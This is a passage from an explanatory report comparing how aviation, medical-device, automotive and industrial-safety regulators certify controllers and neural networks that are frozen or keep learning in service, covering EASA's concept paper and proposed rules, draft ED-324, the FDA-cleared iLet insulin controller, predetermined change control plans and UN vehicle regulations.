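6. Programmers turn the frozen network into software for the flight computer, perhaps with less precise numbers to save memory.
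7. They test the network again on the flight hardware, because the conversion may have changed its answers or made it too slow.
8. Other engineers check the data and the training independently, and the team tests the whole system against the original requirements.

Most of the new work is in step 2. EASA told Halldale that training, validation and test data must accurately represent the operating conditions, and that developers must keep the data sets independent. Independence is easy to get wrong. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 6,000 in ten minutes, but if they all show the same passing aircraft, they are closer to one test than to 6,000. If some of them go into the training set and others into the test set, the network can pass by recognising an encounter it has already seen.

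The operational domain partly replaces traceability. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous essay on EASA's latest concept paper, calls the domain a "proxy" for it. Engineers can no longer link an output to a rule, but they can show that it occurred under conditions the developer had declared the system could handle. This link is much weaker because, unlike a requirement, the domain defines only when the network should produce the right output, not what that output is.

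According to the same essay, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within known bounds. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this standard would exclude most neural networks, however well they performed in steps 5 and 7.

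The W-shaped process also requires the network to be finished midway through. If the camera system kept learning after approval, it would repeat step 4 on every flight with pictures that nobody had checked in step 2, and would use the new weights without going through steps 5 to 8.

### From guidance to proposed rules

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, for models that the developer freezes before approval. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, but the agency can make such objectives binding on a particular project. It did so in *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, after an applicant proposed building a deep neural network into a system. The condition's one substantive requirement is that the applicant comply with every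 applicable objective in the concept paper, then at Issue 1.

In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing general rules in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. The rules are meant to eventually cover all of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they apply to Levels 1 and 2, and to supervised learning (from examples with known answers) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns without known answers).

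EASA told Halldale that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers must train the system offline, introduce updates through controlled, documented changes, and monitor it in service for declining performance. EASA also said it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be.

These rules are not yet in force. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will then apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

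In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stored knowledge) and Level 3 (advanced automation).

Including reinforcement learning matters for controllers because engineers seldom have a list of correct commands for a network to copy. But it would not by itself allow learning in service, since a developer can finish this training before the first flight, as Eschmann and colleagues did with the controllers that RAPTOR imitated. EASA's announcement of Issue 3 does not mention learning in service.

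*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the first V in Issue 3 as managing scenarios and stored knowledge as well as data. This suits reinforcement learning, in which the controller generates its own data by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Step 2 would then have to show that the simulator resembles the real aircraft and that the scenarios cover the domain. An omission like the missing delays in the Rohrs counterexample would affect both training and tests.

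The essay describes two kinds of oversight for advanced automation. In one, a remote person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In the other, an independent system takes over the monitoring. The second sounds much like a run-time monitor and would presumably have the same difficulty with a damaged aircraft.

The essay also describes a proposal to give systems credit for the accidents they prevent. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. The proposal would let a system that demonstrably makes flying safer qualify for an assurance level one grade lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic. Adaptive flight control would gain little, because a controller with enough authority to save a damaged aircraft could also cause a catastrophe if it failed.

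### The industry standard

Industry committees are writing a machine learning standard for use alongside DO-178C, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Pai (2023) explained in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* that the committees want regulators to endorse it as an acceptable means of compliance, which would give it a status similar to DO-178C's.

SAE International and EUROCAE have not yet published ARP6983 / ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave a target of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to resolve. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European committee's page, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

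The August 2025 draft applies only to non-adaptive machine learning with supervised training, up to level C. It treats the trained model and the data processing around it as one unit, called the machine learning constituent. Existing standards cover the rest of the aircraft. A second edition is planned to cover reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans a report on the gaps for June 2027.

SAE International and EUROCAE present the level C limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit is also close to the point where testing stops being practical, since a large fleet could demonstrate the failure rate for level C in weeks but would need years for level B. Above the limit, a certifier would depend much more on proofs, interpretations or confidence in the development process.

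The pitch controller needs level A, so under this draft a network could not do the whole job, though it might do part of it. ARP4754 allows engineers to give one part of a system a lower level if another, independent part guards against the same failure. Where the failure would be catastrophic, one option is to develop one part to level A and the other to at least level C. A level C network with a level A monitor and backup could therefore fit the rules on paper, if the regulator agreed that the network was independent of the monitor and backup. As with other run-time monitors, serious damage would undermine the case for this design.

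### What regulators have approved

The clearest example of accepted AI in the FAA's roadmap is ACAS X, the latest family of collision avoidance systems. Designers of the previous system wrote its logic around particular scenarios. The FAA says ACAS X replaced that logic with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The computation happens during design, and the aircraft carries the results in a table that does not change in flight. An engineer can look up any entry, so ACAS X avoids most of the difficulties of a neural network.

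There is little evidence that regulators have certified neural networks for use in flight. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. He also mentioned work on special conditions for large aeroplanes. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 names no certified system and still describes assistance to aircrew as something people are exploring. A detector that only alerts the pilot would probably need a fairly low assurance level, since the pilot must still keep a visual lookout.

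Most of the other candidates also recognise things or give advice. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists uses such as visual landing aids, runway debris detection and help with maintenance inspections, but not flight control. One finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026 was a cockpit system that helps crews compare their options. Ryan quotes its maker as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". None of these systems is known to adapt in service.

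### Where the FAA and EASA differ

The FAA wants to fit AI into existing regulations and change them only where they prove inadequate. EASA is writing a new framework for all of aviation and then linking it to the existing rules. A manufacturer dealing with the FAA has more room to negotiate but knows less beforehand about what evidence will be enough.

EASA also asks for more kinds of evidence than the FAA. It has objectives for explainability and requires an ethical assessment. The FAA's roadmap covers ethics only where it affects safety, for instance if a system that monitors pilots' health works less well for some ethnic groups.

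EASA and the FAA also describe AI differently. EASA's Level 2 includes "human-AI teaming", in which a person and a system work towards a shared goal. The FAA insists that AI "cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions. The agency worries that treating software as a colleague makes it unclear who is responsible, and may lead pilots to expect human failings from a machine that fails in other ways. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, but a crew that expects its software to notice an unusual problem, as a human colleague might, could be unprepared if the software doesn't.

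For now, the EASA and FAA positions have the same practical result for learning in service. EASA's proposal prohibits it, so EASA would have to amend the proposal to allow it, while the FAA has left open what it might eventually accept.

### Which controllers fit the rules?

The table below applies these policies to the four kinds of controller distinguished at the start, and to a frozen network with a memory.

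| Controller | FAA roadmap | EASA guidance and proposed rules | Draft ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical autopilot, with or without gain scheduling | Ordinary certification | Ordinary certification | Does not apply |
| Neural network with frozen weights | Case by case, with each update assured | Possible at Levels 1 and 2, with limited criticality | Up to level C, if supervised |
| Adaptive law that adjusts a few physical gains | Unclear whether it counts as AI | Unclear whether it counts as AI | Excluded if it counts as machine learning |
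| Neural network that learns in flight | Research topic | Not permitted | Excluded |
| Frozen network that adapts through memory | Definitions conflict | Not settled | Probably excluded as adaptive |

For a frozen network, the training method can determine whether the rules apply. A network trained by reinforcement learning falls outside both NPA 2025-07 and the first issue of ED-324. If the developer then trains a second network to imitate the first, that is supervised learning, because the second network learns from examples with known answers. The second network might therefore qualify even if it behaved identically to the first. But those answers would come from a controller that nobody had assured, so a careful regulator would want to examine the first network too.

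The adaptive law is a harder case. Waller defines machine learning as algorithms "whose performance improves as they are exposed to data" and gives regression analysis as an example. Recursive least squares is a regression that the computer updates with every measurement, so by that definition the controller Rushby sketched uses machine learning that continues in service. EASA's proposal would therefore forbid it, even though an engineer can read every parameter.

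The same reading would also apply to the Kalman filters in airliners' navigation systems, which constantly re-estimate the errors of their own sensors. Regulators have accepted those filters for decades, and EASA is very unlikely to intend to ban them. If simple estimators do not count as AI, however, Rushby's controller is again subject to DO-178C, with all the difficulties that learned gains cause under that standard. A boundary based on what the parameters mean and how much they can change would make more sense than one based on whether the software is called machine learning.

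A network that learns in flight might become acceptable if a verifier checked each update before it entered service, because each set of weights would then be a new version of a learned system. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that learned separately and updated daily would produce 365,000 versions a year. The FAA says that every version needs safety assurance and that the methods should be proportionate, but it doesn't say whether an automatic proof would be enough without an engineer's review.

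The FAA's definitions leave it unclear how to classify RAPTOR, the quadrotor controller with frozen weights and a memory. The roadmap's main text defines a learned system as one that is static in operation. RAPTOR's weights and code never change, so under this definition its developer could submit it for approval as a finished version. But a footnote distinguishes algorithms under the designer's direct control from those that adapt in the operational environment. RAPTOR does adapt, so the footnote would place it among the systems that the FAA has left to research.

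The draft of ED-324 has a similar problem. It covers only non-adaptive machine learning, and SAE International and EUROCAE say they restrict it to offline training to prevent online learning. RAPTOR does no online learning in the usual sense of updating its weights, but it would be odd to call it non-adaptive when it adjusts to a new payload within a flight.

The case for treating RAPTOR as learned is stronger, at least while its memory resets at startup. Every copy then begins each flight in the same condition, so engineers can repeat a test exactly. They would still have to adapt the W-shaped process. Step 1 would have to define the range of aircraft the network may fly and the weather it may fly them in. Step 5 would have to test whole flights, because the right response to a measurement depends on what the network has already experienced. If the memory carried over from one flight to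 the next, copies would diverge as they gained experience, and a certifier could take little reassurance from the frozen weights.

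## How do medicine, road transport and industrial safety approve systems that change?

Aviation has no route for certifying a controller that keeps learning in service, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one in May 2023. The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, controls insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. Too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, and too much can lower their glucose so far that they lose consciousness or die.

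### An insulin controller that learns its user

In automated insulin delivery, the system being controlled is a person. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and every five minutes the software calculates a dose for the pump. The FDA (2023) describes three controllers running in parallel. One supplies basal insulin, the background amount the body needs even without food. Another adds corrections, and the third gives a dose when the user announces a meal. All three adapt to the user, a process described in the FDA's summary as "lifelong adaptive learning".

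The iLet software needs only the user's weight to start. The FDA compared it with an earlier product, Control-IQ, which requires settings such as basal rates and the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate. iLet users report whether a meal contains less carbohydrate than usual for them, the usual amount, or more, instead of counting carbohydrates.

Some things do not adapt. The user can choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, and the software has fixed ceilings on insulin:

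| Type of insulin delivery | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Basal insulin | 11.5 units per hour |
| Automatic correction based on the glucose sensor | 3 units |
| Automatic correction based on a fingerstick test, with the sensor offline | 6 units |
| Dose for an announced meal | 24 units |
| Any single dose | 30 units |

These ceilings limit the controller's output, whereas projection limits what it may learn. They stop very large errors, but a permitted dose can still be dangerous. A common rule of thumb divides 1,800 by a person's daily insulin to estimate how far one unit lowers glucose. For an adult who uses 45 units a day, one unit lowers it by about 40 mg/dL, so an unnecessary correction of 3 units could take glucose from a healthy 120 mg/dL to nearly zero if nobody intervened. A small child who uses 15 units a day is three times as sensitive. The ceilings also apply only to single doses, and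 3 units every five minutes would total 36 units in an hour. Safety therefore depends on the controller learning roughly the right doses.

If the sensor stops sending data, the iLet continues basal insulin based on the user's past needs and accepts fingerstick readings. The FDA wants users to keep these periods as short as possible. Unlike a Simplex backup controller, this fallback depends on what the controller has learned. If the iLet had learned too high a basal dose, it would keep giving that dose with much less feedback to correct it.

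### The rules for this class of device

The FDA cleared the iLet because it was "substantially equivalent" to Control-IQ, which means that it had the same intended use and performed comparably. It therefore had to meet the special controls that the FDA had written for Control-IQ's class of device, set out in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). The main ones require the maker to:

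- provide clinical data that represent the intended users and uses
- show in a study that those users can operate the device safely
- keep treatment safe when the sensor or pump loses its connection
- trace every hazard to a control, and validate each control in the final design
- record commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections
- collect data after release, if the FDA considers it necessary, to watch for rare harms

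None of these special controls mentions learning. They require makers to trace hazards to safeguards, rather than requirements to parameters. A maker can do this without knowing what basal dose the software will learn for a particular user. Paul and colleagues took a similar approach in their runway study, but medicine has an advantage because doctors already know the main ways insulin harms people.

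The required log does not have to include the learned values, so an investigator could see that the controller had ordered 3 units and still not know why.

### What the trial tested

The main trial enrolled 440 people aged six and over at 16 US sites. Researchers randomly assigned them to the iLet or to standard care, in which they kept taking insulin in their usual way and used a continuous glucose sensor. According to diaTribe's *Bionic Pancreas Improves A1C and Time in Range*, the main comparison covered 219 people on the iLet and 107 on standard care. The other 114 were adults who used the iLet with a different insulin, Fiasp.

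The trial tested the software's learning rule on 219 participants. Each participant's body was a different system to control, so the software learned a separate set of doses for each. Certifiers of adaptive flight controllers lack a comparable sample because there is no population of damaged airliners to test on.

The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the previous two or three months. After 13 weeks it was about half a percentage point lower with the iLet than with standard care. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report, reports that HbA1c fell by at least half a percentage point in 43 per cent of the adults in the main iLet group, against 17 per cent of those on standard care. The comparison was fairly demanding because 31 per cent of all participants already used a partly automated insulin system when the trial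 began.

The trial gave good evidence that the iLet lowers average glucose, but the safety results are less clear. HCPLive's *iLet Bionic Pancreas Improves Glycemic Control* reports 17.7 episodes of severe low glucose per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 with standard care, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over 13 weeks, those rates correspond to about ten episodes with the iLet and three with standard care. With so few episodes, the data are compatible with anything from about half the rate of standard care to six times the rate, so the trial could not rule out a substantial increase in severe lows.

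Reports also differ on ketoacidosis. HCPLive reports no cases in either arm, while the FDA counts two in the iLet group, both after failures of the infusion set, the tube and needle that deliver the insulin. The FDA may have included the adults on Fiasp. Pump equipment problems also caused the most frequent adverse event with the iLet, high glucose, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management*. A controller cannot compensate for a blocked tube by learning the user's needs.

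All four studies reviewed in *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* lasted 13 weeks, which is short for a device meant to keep learning for as long as it is used. Slow drift, or a poor response to pregnancy or ageing, could appear much later.

### Why a trial is more useful here than in aviation

Glucose is easy to measure. The 219 people on the iLet produced up to 5.7 million sensor readings, and each one showed how well the controller was working. By contrast, most flights of an adaptive aircraft would provide no evidence of how it handles damage.

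People with diabetes also have more time to react than a pilot, who may have only seconds. Injected insulin takes effect over hours, so an alarm can wake the user, who can eat some sugar.

The most important difference from aviation is the failure rate that the evidence has to support. People on standard care had an episode of severe low blood sugar about once in 81,000 hours, so a trial can compare a new controller with a treatment that already carries a noticeable risk. The main iLet group accumulated about 480,000 hours of use. Testing an airliner's controller to the standard for catastrophic failures would take 3 billion hours without a failure, more than 6,000 times the iLet group's total.

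By the same arithmetic, the trial can show only so much about rare faults in the iLet. A fault that occurred once in 10 million hours would probably not have appeared in the trial, but it would occur about 88 times if 100,000 people used the device continuously for a year. This is a strong reason to collect data after release. A single fault would harm one person rather than a plane full of passengers.

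### Changes approved in advance

The iLet's doses change while its learning rule stays the same. A maker may also want to change the software itself, for example by retraining a model on data from new patients. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA normally assesses a device at one point in time and requires a new submission for many later changes. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA another option, the predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker get approval for certain changes before making them.

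The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how they will be developed and validated, and their likely impact. The December 2024 version gives detailed advice on what this involves.

The maker first lists a limited number of specific changes and says whether people or software will make them. It also says whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. For each change, the maker then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It has to set the pass marks in advance. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. Finally, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

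The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, gives the example of software that highlights possible cancers in live images. The plan for changing the software allows retraining to make it faster, provided that its accuracy does not fall below a set level. A version that is 20 per cent faster and equally accurate can go into use without another submission. The maker needs a new submission to use a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not include that change.

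The FDA will also consider automatic updates, including continuous ones. It warns that they add complexity, suggests limits on how far they may go, and encourages makers to discuss them with the agency early. This is more permissive than EASA's proposed ban, but the FDA does not promise to approve such plans.

Errors in the test add up over frequent automatic updates, as they do for a network verifier. If a test wrongly passed 5 per cent of harmful updates and the software produced one harmful update a week, the chance that at least one would pass within a year would be about 93 per cent.

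A maker can test a model for general use on patients from other hospitals, but it can't test a locally adapted controller this way, because there is no independent group of people identical to the patient it was tuned for. The maker instead has to show that its method of adapting works across many patients, as the iLet trial did, and then monitor each patient.

If a maker departs from its plan, the device would generally be in breach of US law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. An update that fails its pass mark therefore cannot go out under the plan, even if the maker thinks it is an improvement.

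Few makers use these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, only 43 had one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the plans publicly covered the four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. Doctors whose devices have one of the other plans may struggle to find out how those devices could change.

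### Road vehicles and their makers

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. For automated driving, the authority also assesses the company. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver attends to something else. Under it, the authority audits how the maker manages safety, examines the maker's analysis of the system's hazards, and tests the car on a track and on public roads.

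In January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general. They call for a safety case, an audited safety management system, tests, and monitoring and reporting in service. Each source of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. A track test shows how a car handled one pedestrian on one day, and an audit shows whether the company looks for situations that its tests didn't cover. Reports from service can then reveal problems that neither the tests nor the audit found.

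UN Regulation No. 156 requires a carmaker to have a certified process for managing software updates, and the certificate lasts at most three years. Before each update, the maker has to work out whether it affects anything that the authority approved. If it does, the maker has to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. This would probably apply to a change in how hard the car brakes for a pedestrian, but not to a new colour scheme for the map. An identification number links the car's software to its approval, so an inspector can check that the car is running an approved version.

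This works well when a company trains a model centrally and sends the same version to every car. It would work badly if each car kept learning from its own journeys, because cars with the same identification number could end up braking differently.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, helps manufacturers build the safety argument for AI in vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI, the quality of its data, the evidence that it is safe enough, and monitoring after release. It supplements older standards on faults in vehicle electronics and on hazards that arise without a fault. An authority could use the resulting evidence when it assesses a car, but compliance is not itself an approval.

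The United States relies more on oversight after release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the federal road safety agency investigates crashes and can order recalls. Some states also require permits for driverless cars. This oversight depends on companies reporting honestly, which Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, failed to do.

In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first report to federal investigators left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled its cars to change the software.

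The crash also shows that a fallback is not always safe. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but here it caused further injury because the software had wrongly assessed the situation. A monitor designed for an undamaged aircraft could make a similar error once the aircraft is damaged.

### Industrial plants and nuclear reactors

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure per 100,000 to 1 million hours. SIL 4 allows one per 100 million to 1 billion hours, which is close to aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

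The software design table in the current edition, from 2010, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation for or against them at SIL 1. A developer can still use a technique that is not recommended, but has to justify it and get the assessor's agreement.

Both entries are narrower than they sound. The first concerns AI that corrects faults in a system, and the second concerns software that rearranges itself across the hardware that still works after a partial failure. Neither describes a network that engineers train and then freeze, or a controller that adjusts one gain. Either system would still have to meet the standard's other requirements, including a specification of the safety function and evidence that the software carries it out, so an assessor could reject a learning controller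 without relying on either entry.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more detailed and sorts AI into three groups by how well engineers can assure it. Existing safety standards are enough for the first group, engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods for the second, and no adequate methods are known for the third. The report also classifies AI by how the system uses it. A network that decides when to shut down a furnace needs much stronger evidence than one that only helps engineers design the furnace. ISO and IEC intended the successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to be a specification with requirements, guidance and worked examples, which would give assessors firmer criteria to check against.

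Engineers in industry often keep the learned controller out of the safety function. Suppose a learning controller sets a furnace's fuel flow, and a separate sensor and valve cut the fuel if the temperature passes 900°C. This shutdown system can be simple and fixed, but what the controller learns still affects the risk. If the shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed and the controller overheats the furnace ten times a year, a dangerous failure occurs about once in 100 years. If the controller learns to run the furnace closer to the limit and overheats it 100 times a year, that becomes about once in ten years. Engineers therefore have to monitor how often the shutdown system acts as well as whether it works.

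Nuclear regulators take a similar approach. In September 2024 the regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. They want safeguards to reflect the consequences of a failure and how much the AI does without human involvement. Software that helps staff search maintenance records needs far less evidence than software that moves control rods. The paper doesn't set out a method of approval, so a company that wanted to use a learning controller for a safety function would still have to persuade the regulator under existing nuclear rules.

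### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows for high-risk systems that go on learning after release. Article 15 requires their makers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Such a loop could arise if an insulin controller wrongly learned to give small doses at breakfast and the user responded by eating less. Glucose would stay normal, and the data would seem to confirm that the small dose was right.

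Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. However, changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance, described them in the technical documentation and included them in the first assessment. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plan, but the Act does not specify how much a system may change or what tests each change must pass. Harmonised standards and the assessors would have to supply those details.

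The Act affects cars and aircraft less directly, because the EU plans to apply the Act's requirements to them through existing vehicle and aviation law. The Act therefore does not override EASA's proposed ban on learning in operation.

As adopted, the EU AI Act would apply its rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to listed uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

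### A version, a range or an organisation

Regulators in these fields approve different things, and their systems have different fallbacks.

| Case | What the regulator or assessor approves | If the design changes beyond that | If the system cannot cope in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLet | A learning rule with ceilings on its doses | The maker may need a new submission | Basal insulin from past needs, then action by the user |
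| FDA change control plan | A version and a described range of changes | The maker usually needs a new submission | Depends on the device |
| UN rules for automated cars | A vehicle type, its software and the maker's safety management | The authority extends the approval or grants a new one | The driver takes over, or the car stops |
| IEC 61508 | A safety function at a stated integrity level | Engineers analyse the change and repeat the affected checks | The plant usually shuts down |
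| Learned system in aviation | A version | The developer assures the new version | A pilot or conventional controller takes over |

Approving a version gives a regulator the clearest evidence, because the tested system is the one in use, but it rules out learning in service. Approving a range allows learning if someone can define the range in terms a test or monitor can check, such as the largest permitted dose. Assessing the organisation helps when updates are too frequent for the regulator to examine each one closely, but it gives weaker evidence about any one update. The Cruise case shows how much this approach depends on the company's honesty.

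The last column of the table helps explain why some fields can tolerate more change than others. A user can switch off an insulin pump and inject by hand, a car can usually stop, and a furnace can cool down. An airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, even if damage has left it without a safe fallback.

Some aviation uses are much closer to the insulin case. A controller that learns to trim a healthy aircraft for lower fuel consumption, one of the uses Rushby favoured, would produce a measurable result on every flight. Within a few weeks, an airline could compare hundreds of flights with and without the controller to see whether it saved fuel. The safety case would rest on the monitor and conventional backup, as in any Simplex design.
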